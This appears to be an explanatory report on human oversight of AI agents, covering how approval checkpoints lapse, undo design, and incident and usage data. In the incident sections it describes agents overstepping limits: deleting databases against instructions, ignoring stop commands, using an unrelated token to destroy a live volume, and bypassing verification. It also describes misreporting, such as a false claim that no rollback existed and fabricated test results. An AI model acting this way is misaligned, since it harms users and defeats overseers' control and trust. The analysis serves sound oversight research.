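# Human oversight of AI agents that draft, route and update records: where it lapses and how to design checkpoints

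## How these agents work and where human review can drop out

An AI agent is software that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as email, a calendar or a database. Some offices now give agents whole pieces of routine work. The agent reads an incoming message, drafts the answer, picks the person who should handle the matter and updates the records. Human oversight means that people monitor this work and can correct or stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that policymakers, developers and the companies that deploy agents broadly agree on the need for oversight, but add that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable.

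An agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text and so cannot open a mailbox itself. The model receives the task, the message and a list of available tools, and writes a request to call one of the tools with certain values. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which writes the next request, and so on until the task ends. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that sequences the steps, validates outputs and manages failures. Human approval also belongs in the harness, after the model writes a request and before the software carries it out.

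### One message in a law office

In this invented example, a small employment law office uses an AI agent for intake. On the evening of Friday 18 September, Dana Reyes writes to the office's general address to ask whether it can help her. She explains that Harlow Freight dismissed her in the spring and that on 8 September she received a letter giving her ninety days from receipt to file a lawsuit. The agent processes her message before anyone returns to work.

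| Step | Tool called | System changed | Decision made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Mailbox: read | None, apart from a label on the message | This is a new enquiry about a dismissal, with a time limit |
| Reply | Mailbox: save draft, then send | The office's mailbox, then Ms Reyes's | What the office tells her and what it leaves unsaid |
| Assign the matter | Conflict list and staff directory: search; task queue: add | Task queue | The office may take the case, and a particular lawyer gets it |
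| Open a case record | Case database: create | Case database | Who the client is, who the opponent is, what kind of case this is |
| Enter the deadline | Calendar: create event | Shared calendar | The ninety days began on 8 September, so the last day is 7 December |

The mailbox, queue, database and calendar are the agent's connected platforms, which are separate software systems that one agent can read from and write to in a single task. Only the assignment, out of the five decisions, looks much like a decision. But if an agent counts the ninety days from the date of the email, it puts 17 December in the calendar, ten days too late, and the entry looks as tidy as a correct one.

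Together, products on sale cover much of this work. Clio, which makes law-practice software, advertises an intake agent that monitors a firm's inbox, answers questions, checks each enquiry against the firm's conflict rules and, if the firm allows it, books a consultation. This is Clio's own description, and LawNext's *Clio Grows Clio Grow with Launch of Grow AI* (2026) notes that its reporter had not seen the product. Garcia's *Clio + 365agents* documents another vendor's agent, which answers calls, creates or updates the caller's contact entry and opens a draft case. Clio's *Meet Manage AI* describes software that reads court documents and picks out the deadlines. Courts also use agents. Butler's *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings* (2026) reports that Palm Beach County in Florida has put up to five million filed documents through a system that classifies them, extracts data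 and routes them.

### What the manual process checked

Without the agent, a paralegal would have opened the message on Monday morning. No procedure required her to check for conflicts of interest at that point, but she had typed "Harlow Freight" on an invoice in August and would have paused when she recognized the name. She would have taken the file to a lawyer, who would also have read the facts, and she would have asked for the letter in order to enter the date. These checks were part of handling the message, so they appear on no list of controls, and an office that automates the handling can lose them without intending to.

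Logins also helped ensure human review, because the person who approved a step usually carried it out under their own name and password. A lawyer who disliked a reply, for example, did not send it. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) describe the same arrangement in software work. A programmer who approved a change on GitHub, a site for shared code, typically also held the credential needed to merge it, which tied the approval to the merge. An agent can now hold that credential while a person reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can be merged without that person's approval.

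The intake agent that Garcia documents connects to Clio through OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder grant a program access without sharing a password. The agent can then open a case record on its own, and it waits for a lawyer's approval only if someone built it to wait. The log is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an entry recording a person's approval does not show which version of the document, which route through the workflow or which rules the approval covered.

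### Five ways review lapses

An oversight lapse occurs when no person effectively examines a consequential step, although the process assumes that someone did. The lapse is silent when nothing alerts people to the missing review.

Human review drops out most simply when one path through the workflow has no checkpoint. Suppose the office wants a lawyer to approve every reply to a new client. Ms Reyes consulted the office about a lease in 2023, so the agent finds her in the database, treats her as an existing client and follows the branch that sends replies without approval. The approval step is still in the workflow, but only on the branch for new clients. The workflow fails a condition that *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) states exactly: every path from the start of a workflow to a sensitive tool must pass through a human step. If the tool can still be reached after the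 human steps are deleted from the diagram, the condition is not met.

Many published designs have no human step. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect language models to services such as Gmail. They found an explicit human gate between the model and an outside action in 167 templates (2.78%). In 4,101 (68.32%), the model's output could reach an outside service and they detected no such gate. The figure of 167 may overstate human review, because it includes any template with at least one gated path, even if other paths had no gate. But people share these templates for others to adapt, and nobody knows how many users add an approval step before switching one on. Some templates only save replies as Gmail drafts, so a person still has to send them even though the diagram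 shows no gate.

A checkpoint on the right path fails if the reviewer approves without looking. On Monday the lawyer finds thirty proposals waiting. Last week's were nearly all fine, and he approves the Reyes calendar entry, with 17 December in it, after reading only the subject line. This is nominal review, which means approving something without examining its content. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the habit to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's user has to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. The less often the agent needs help, the less the user knows about the state of the work when it does, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

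Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't show how carefully they review the prompts, since it could reflect inattention or a stream of mostly harmless requests. Some prompts also leave out information that users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command without its effect, so even an attentive user could not have judged it. Records kept after an approval may not show whether it was careful or reflexive. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) lists the fields that GitHub's audit log keeps for a submitted review, and none of them covers what the approver assessed.

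Even a careful approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose the lawyer approves the new case record at ten on Monday, after a clean conflict search. Over lunch, a partner takes on Harlow Freight as a client, which creates a conflict. At two, the agent reaches the case in its queue and opens it based on the morning's approval. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar problem in banking in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. A user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account, but another payment settled first. The transfer went ahead in all four approved test cases with each of three language models.

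Deng and colleagues also replayed public n8n workflows that contain an approval step. In 4 of the 59 that allowed a fair comparison, the protected action ran even after the reviewer chose Reject. One of those four sent a customer a reply without checking which button the reviewer had pressed. The team chose cases likely to expose faults, so these figures show that the failure occurs but are weak evidence of how common it is.

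Routing can keep an item from reaching a reviewer. The agent might mistake a message that mentions Harlow Freight and a letter for a courier's notice and file it under deliveries. There would then be no draft, case record or calendar entry for anyone to approve, so requiring approval for every outgoing action would not help Ms Reyes. Xavier and colleagues describe a similar failure in a hypothetical email agent, where a developer forgets to connect the drafting step for normal-priority messages to the sending step. Urgent messages still go out, but normal-priority ones stop at the draft and no error appears.

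A standing permission lets an agent take all future actions of a given type without asking. The office allows its agent to confirm appointment times, which seems safe. In October a personnel manager at Harlow Freight writes to ask when "the Reyes meeting" is. The agent replies with the time, so Harlow, the opponent, now knows that Ms Reyes has seen a lawyer. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking only of requests from clients. Users often grant standing permissions out of fatigue, and some accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had approved actions in advance. People file reports when something has gone wrong, so this figure can't be used to estimate how risky advance approval is.

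In most of these cases the office's output still looks normal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out more generally that reviewers can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets past them. The Reyes calendar entry has the wrong date from the first evening, but the error does no visible harm until 8 December.

### Three checkpoints, and what people can still undo

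A checkpoint is a planned point where a person or program examines an agent's work, before or after it takes effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that handing work to an agent moves the labour of checking to before, during and after execution, rather than removing it. The three basic checkpoints roughly match these stages.

An approval gate stops the agent from acting until a person or an authorised check approves. The lawyer reads the reply to Ms Reyes before it goes out, which leaves her without an answer all weekend. A gate can also let the person change the action before approving it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both plain confirmation and a mode that returns control to the person, who can change the values first, for instance by correcting 17 December to 7 December.

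In review after the action, the agent proceeds and someone checks its work later. On Monday the paralegal compares the weekend's calendar entries with the letters they came from. If she also checks the messages the agent took no action on, she can find the enquiry filed under deliveries, which no gate would have caught.

Under escalation, the agent runs until the software detects a warning sign and alerts a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes reviews that designers fix in advance from those the software triggers at runtime, when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. For the intake agent, a warning sign might be a time limit with no date of receipt, or a company name similar to one on the client list. Escalation takes little reviewer time, but it works only if the software detects the sign.

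How late a check can come depends on whether anyone can still repair the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes an action as reversible if the earlier state can be restored exactly, which requires three conditions. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. If exact restoration is not possible but a further step can lead to an acceptable state at a known cost, the action is compensable. If neither is possible, the action is irreversible.

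A sent email fails the third condition once it arrives. Researchers disagree about how serious that is. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. For an office, the answer seems to depend on the content. A correction is good enough for a wrong appointment time, but it can't undo telling Harlow Freight that Ms Reyes has a lawyer.

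An edited record is easy to undo at first. On Friday night anyone with access can change 17 December back to 7 December, and nothing remains of the mistake. But Clio advertises software that runs workflows when a case changes, and people also act on the dates in their calendars. By Monday noon a reminder with the wrong date may have gone to Ms Reyes, and her lawyer may have booked leave for the second week of December. Correcting the record won't recall the reminder or cancel the leave. An edit is reversible only until someone outside receives it or another system acts on it, so a review after the action has to happen before then.

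Undoing an agent's change can also erase later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files, restoring the saved original wiped out a colleague's later edit in all eight cases that had one. A more selective method removed only the agent's change and kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The files were synthetic, but the office would face the same problem if it rolled the Reyes record back to Friday, because it would also lose the phone number that the paralegal added on Monday. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore recommends that the undo screen mark every effect the software cannot reverse. How to sort actions into classes is also unsettled. When Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 tools from the pair's own draft list, his rating matched the draft for only 75.

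Six kinds of evidence bear on how often review lapses and what prevents lapses, and none can replace the others. An incident report can establish that a failure happened, and often how, but not the rate of failure, because organisations choose what to report. Usage records count approvals and interruptions in real work but don't show whether anyone read the proposal. Experiments on human reviewers can measure how many planted errors people miss, usually on tasks the researchers built. Software tests such as those of Deng and colleagues show that a mechanism fails under stated conditions. Papers on engineering designs mostly show that a design is feasible; Bindschaedler and colleagues worked from existing records and artificial faults, and did not compare their design with an approval process in use. Legal texts establish what an office must do but don't show whether any office does it.

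## Incident reports from agents working on live systems

Most detailed accounts of agents' mistakes come from people who lost something and posted about it on the social network X. In three of the best-documented cases, the agent deleted things even though the user had told it to ask first or had given it rules against destructive commands.

### Three deletions

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an application with the agent of Replit, an online coding platform. The agent could write code and change the application's live database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent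 had also been told to show every proposed change before making it, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Both safeguards seem to have been instructions, with nothing between the agent and the database to enforce them, which makes this an example of a path without a checkpoint, one of the five lapses.

Lemkin noticed the deletion by the next day at the latest, since his post of 18 July places it at the end of "yesterday". The agent told him that nobody could undo it, and he seems to have believed this. But The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records the agent's claim as incorrect. The page also lists fabricated test results and fake data. After a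 failure like this, the agent's account of what can be repaired is unreliable.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. In posts reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), she wrote that she had told it to take no action until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. Yue says her instruction to wait disappeared at that point. The agent then began deleting emails in bulk.

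The Meta AI director was watching the OpenClaw agent, so she noticed within minutes that it was deleting her emails. A screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. At least one command in the screenshot was meant to move messages to the trash rather than erase them, so she may have been able to restore some.

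This path also lacked a checkpoint, because once the sentence was gone, nothing else stopped the agent from acting on the mailbox. That explanation comes from Yue, though, and she had doubts about it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one.

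The third deletion hit PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the agent found a mismatch between login details and tried to fix it. It searched for an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It used that token to tell Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

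Several things should have prevented this. The project's rules barred the agent from running destructive commands unless someone asked for them, and Cursor advertised guardrails for the same purpose. Railway's web dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted them immediately. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave standing access to everything in the account, much more than the company knew it had granted.

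Crane and Railway disagree about who is to blame for the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup steps did not make it obvious which to choose.

Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, because his newest usable backup was three months old. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway keeps separate off-site copies, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to its API.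 But the recovery on Monday came too late for the businesses that had no record of the people who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars.

Crane and many who shared his post emphasized the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model asked to explain an action produces a plausible account whether or not it matches the real cause. The token, the API call and the missing delay are better established, because Railway confirmed them.

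### Instructions and enforced blocks

An instruction to ask first is text in the model's input. The model usually follows it, but the surrounding software does not enforce it. Compaction can remove the instruction, as it apparently did for Yue. Even when the instruction remains, the model can still write a forbidden request, and the software will carry it out. Yue's attempts to stop the agent from her phone had the same weakness, since they were also messages asking it to stop.

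When a block is enforced outside the model, the harness, the login or the receiving system refuses a certain kind of call, or holds it until a person confirms, regardless of what the model has read or forgotten. Crane calls the rules in a prompt "advisory, not enforcing", and he mostly asks for enforcement. He wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored away from the data they protect.

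The law office can instruct its intake agent to wait for a lawyer before replying to Ms Reyes. It can also block the agent from sending the reply by giving it a mail login that can save drafts but not send them. The reply then stays in the drafts folder even if the instruction drops out of the conversation.

Instructions can also fail when the agent appears to be following them. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. A folder of copies contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to files stored elsewhere. While clearing out the copies, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 of the originals in under two minutes. If the agent's account had lacked permission to change the originals, the same mistake would have produced an error message. The only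 source for the incident is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence.

An enforced block covers only the route on which someone installed it, as the difference between Railway's dashboard and its API shows. An agent may also be able to switch a check off. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips verification. In another example, which closely resembles the PocketOS incident, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

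### Errors that looked like ordinary work

A gate on destructive commands would not have helped in the next group of cases, because nothing in them looked destructive.

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question from an internal forum. The Information, which saw the incident report, writes that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could reach sensitive company and user data. The agent needed access only to the forum to cause this exposure. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. The company ended the exposure and said that nobody had misused user data.

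Here too, the agent could go from analysing a question to publishing an answer without passing a checkpoint. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the person who acted on the answer knew it came from a bot and could have made other checks. Both accounts can be true, because the employee who read the post was the last person who could have reviewed the answer, but nobody had given them that job.

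On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case, and the motion contained citations that an AI tool had invented. People filed the text the tool supplied, so this is a failure in checking a draft rather than an agent acting alone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) prints the letter of apology from Andrew Dietderich, the partner responsible. The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using such tools, told them to verify everything, and had a separate process for reviewing citations. The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review missed the invented citations, along with other errors that seem to have been partly or wholly human.

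Dietderich learned of the errors on the evening of Thursday 16 April, a week after the filing, and only because the opposing firm had found them. This warning prompted his firm's thorough review (Barago, 2026, *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*). The firm filed a corrected motion with the changes marked, but by then the court and the opponents had had the original for days. Nominal review is the closest match among the five lapses, but the letter doesn't establish it, since a reviewer might have checked some citations carefully and missed others.

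Corrections also need checking. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) describes a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery that contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. The corrected version the lawyers filed still misdescribed cases and misstated the law. According to the court, the lawyers merely removed the quotation marks and blamed a paralegal's review.

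A general practice in London used Annie, a tool made by Anima Health, to summarise incoming documents for patients' files. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that an Annie summary in one man's record wrongly listed type 2 diabetes and likely angina, along with medicines and doses. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

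The practice required a person to review each document before filing it, and a spokesperson for the health service says the reviewer spotted the mistake. The reviewer began correcting the summary but was distracted and saved the original version. The error surfaced when the patient received an invitation to diabetic eye screening and a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis the next day. The record dated the diagnosis to late 2024 and Nolan published in July 2025, so the entry may have gone uncorrected for months.

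This case best fits the outdated approval lapse, although imperfectly, because the version that took effect was not the one the reviewer had judged correct. A gate that required someone to press "save" would have counted the document as reviewed. The spokesperson called the incident a one-off human error, but another health service employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

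The evidence for misrouting is thinner. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used an AI tool to sort recruits by their résumés. Those with police experience were to take four weeks of online training, and everyone else eight weeks in person. Police1, citing NBC News, reports that the tool allegedly put people on the short course because their résumés contained words such as "officer". If so, this was a routing lapse that let recruits skip the training that would have shown whether they were ready.

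The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* attributes the claim to two unnamed sources. Particle.news' *ICE AI Hiring Error Sent Undertrained Recruits Into the Field, Report Says* adds that the agency found the mistake in mid-autumn 2025, began reviewing recruits by hand and ordered those affected back for full training. It is unclear how long the error had lasted, and officials reportedly did not know how many people it affected or whether any of them had made arrests.

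### Three near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff use its coding agent with an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks proposed actions. In the post announcing this mode as the default, Anthropic describes three actions that the reviewer stopped inside the company. In the first, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In the second, it tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small units of running software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

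The third example resembles PocketOS at an earlier stage. If the role had gone through, the agent would have held a standing permission far beyond its task, perhaps without causing any immediate harm that would prompt someone to check. The first shows how an ordinary obstacle can turn an internal action into an external one. Anthropic reported all three itself, having chosen them for a product announcement, and did not publish the session records, so outsiders can't check how close each came to causing damage. All three are also cases where the reviewer succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

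Anthropic's internal log includes failures that happened before this reviewer existed or without its help. Agents deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction and uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic now has "hard denies" for some actions, such as sending company code or secrets outside. The reviewer should refuse these actions even if the user asks, so the user has to leave the mode or run the command personally. This enforcement is outside the agent's own model, but it still depends on a second model classifying the action correctly.

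### Which errors people find and publish

People noticed the three deletions within minutes or, in Lemkin's case, by the next day. The false citations lasted a week, and the false diagnosis probably lasted months. These few cases can't establish a rule about delay, but the deletions were likely noticed sooner because an empty database is obvious to anyone who opens it, while a false entry in a complete record looks like every other entry.

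Errors that leave nothing visibly missing can repeat for a long time. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a file but read the entire file each time, including passwords for live systems. It sent the contents to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. NordLayer supplied the story and has a commercial interest in it, because its monitoring product recorded the sessions.

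An older failure, which did not involve AI, better shows how long misrouting can last. Some general practices in England did not complete patients' registrations, so those patients' details never reached the screening systems. Digital Health's *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* (2025) reports that the problem dated back to 2008 and that 5,261 people received no invitation. The health service disclosed it in March 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS patient screening invitations* (2025) explains that nobody told patients of the error and that it did not affect their access to other services. They therefore had little reason to suspect anything. Ms Reyes would be in a similar position if the agent filed her enquiry under deliveries. She might assume the office was not interested and go elsewhere, and the office would not find out.

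Publication further filters the cases we know about. Lemkin, Yue and Crane all had an audience on X, and their stories were dramatic. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same API and asked for help in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent made the call. Few people heard about the loss, and Railway changed the API only after Crane's post. The false citations became public because opponents read court filings closely and the apology itself went to the court. Nobody outside a law office has the same reason to read its calendar or task queue, so errors there are less likely to become public.

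Collecting more reports does not remove these filters. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera gathered public reports of incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news summary, Cyera examined 7,246 reports, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137 cases, and 65 of those, close to half, involved deleted data. Deletion's share of all the damage agents do may be smaller, because deletions are much easier to notice and write about. Like other incident reports, the collection can't yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without harm in those years.

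Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. This seems plausible for cases like PocketOS, where no one had asked for the deletion and anyone reading a confirmation request would probably have refused it. But the estimate depends on the person reading the request. At the London practice, someone had read the summary and knew it was wrong, but it still went into the record.

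## Usage records from agents in daily work

Anthropic has published the fullest records of how people supervise an agent in daily work. They cover Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. Until mid-August 2026, by default it asked the user before doing either. Hospitals and courts have also published some records of people working with AI-drafted replies and automatic routing.

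### Approvals, rejected plans and standing permissions

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Careful users could produce the same rate if 97% of the requested actions were acceptable.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970, which is an approval rate of 97%. More generally, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *h* the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of good requests that the reviewer rejects. Then:

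rejection rate = *b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Anthropic's figure puts the left side at 3%, but all three quantities on the right are unknown. The hypothetical reviewers below each approve 970 of 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Skims | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
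| Rejects 3% at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands. The people answering the prompts may also have changed, since anyone who tired of the prompts could switch them off. Anthropic does not report the period or the number of prompts behind either rate, so the two figures are weak evidence of a trend.

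Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. This shows that they don't approve everything, but some of the gap probably comes from differences between the two kinds of request. A user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better. A permission prompt usually interrupts work that the user has already asked for, so refusing delays it. Neither rejection rate measures how often people catch something dangerous.

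To tell careful review from nominal review, Anthropic would need to know which requests were bad. Specialists could grade a random sample of approved and rejected requests without seeing the users' decisions. Their grades would show how many harmful requests users let through, and whether users rejected risky requests more often than harmless ones. Another method is to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real items but prevented from taking effect. Anthropic used something similar in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

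Response times would help a little. Someone who approves a long script in half a second hasn't read it, but half a second may be enough for a request to list the files in a folder. A record of what the reviewer opened would be more useful. The law office could record whether the lawyer opened Ms Reyes's message before approving the date of 17 December, because the lawyer could not have spotted the mistake from the subject line alone.

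The approval rate also leaves out every action that doesn't trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for Bash, the program through which Claude Code runs typed commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. By Anthropic's count, 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, and a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a typed command can, so allowing an interpreter is nearly equivalent to allowing every command.

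Users started 25% of interactive sessions with all permission prompts switched off. Over time, 62% of users had either started a session this way or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash.

These figures are better evidence of missing review than the 97% is, because when the agent did not ask, nobody has to guess how attentive the user was. A missing prompt isn't always an oversight lapse, though. Some programmers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage, and others examine the finished code before releasing it. Anthropic does not report how many sessions without prompts had either protection.

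### More autonomy and more interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) compares accounts by the number of sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

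Experienced users may interrupt agents more often because they have become less careful. On this reading, after hundreds of sessions without a disaster, they stop checking individual actions, so more of the work goes wrong before they notice. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Instead of approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, they let the agent run, watch it, and step in when needed.

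The reasons for the interruptions only partly support the second reading. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that someone was following the work. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% also held for experienced users, they would be adding context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

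The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so an account needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published. Someone who uses a coding agent that heavily may have trusted it from the first week. Anthropic offers two more explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Following the same people over time would help settle which explanations are right, especially if the records showed whether they interrupted the agent before or after it made a mistake.

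Even if the second reading is right, watching an agent and intervening works only when there is time to do so. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. An intake agent could probably handle Ms Reyes's message about as quickly on a Friday evening, when nobody at the office is watching, and nobody can recall the reply once it is sent. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic acknowledges, because programmers can run the code and test it before release. Checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take considerable effort and as much expertise as doing the work.

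Besides Claude Code, the study covered 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action from the surrounding text. Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

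The 0.8% figure is not a good guide to office work because nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times before anything leaves the computer. The intake agent needs about eight tool calls to deal with Ms Reyes, and one of them sends an email.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Approval and interruption counts don't show whether anything went wrong. In its August post, Anthropic tried to compare outcomes directly, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, from 0 for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, through 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the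 user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% for sessions with Anthropic's automated reviewer. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and the monitoring may flag the two groups at different rates. Suppose it flags 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 sessions with the automated reviewer. The ranking would then reverse, with 0.63 harmful flagged sessions per 1,000 under manual approval and 0.72 under the automated reviewer. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions it graded. Sessions with the automated reviewer may well get more flags because they tend to run longer, although longer sessions also have more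 chances to cause harm.

Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. Every account had also agreed to let Anthropic use its data, which companies with sensitive systems may be less willing to do. The model that graded the actions could misread what a user authorised in the same way as the automated reviewer, and so count a harmful action as requested. Anthropic ran the whole analysis and published it in the post that announced the automated reviewer as the new default.

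It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in the manual group a person had approved. Standing permissions still apply in manual mode, so some of those actions may have run without a prompt. In automated mode, the software sets aside the broadest standing permissions and sends the commands they would have allowed to the automated reviewer. The comparison may therefore be partly between automated review and no review.

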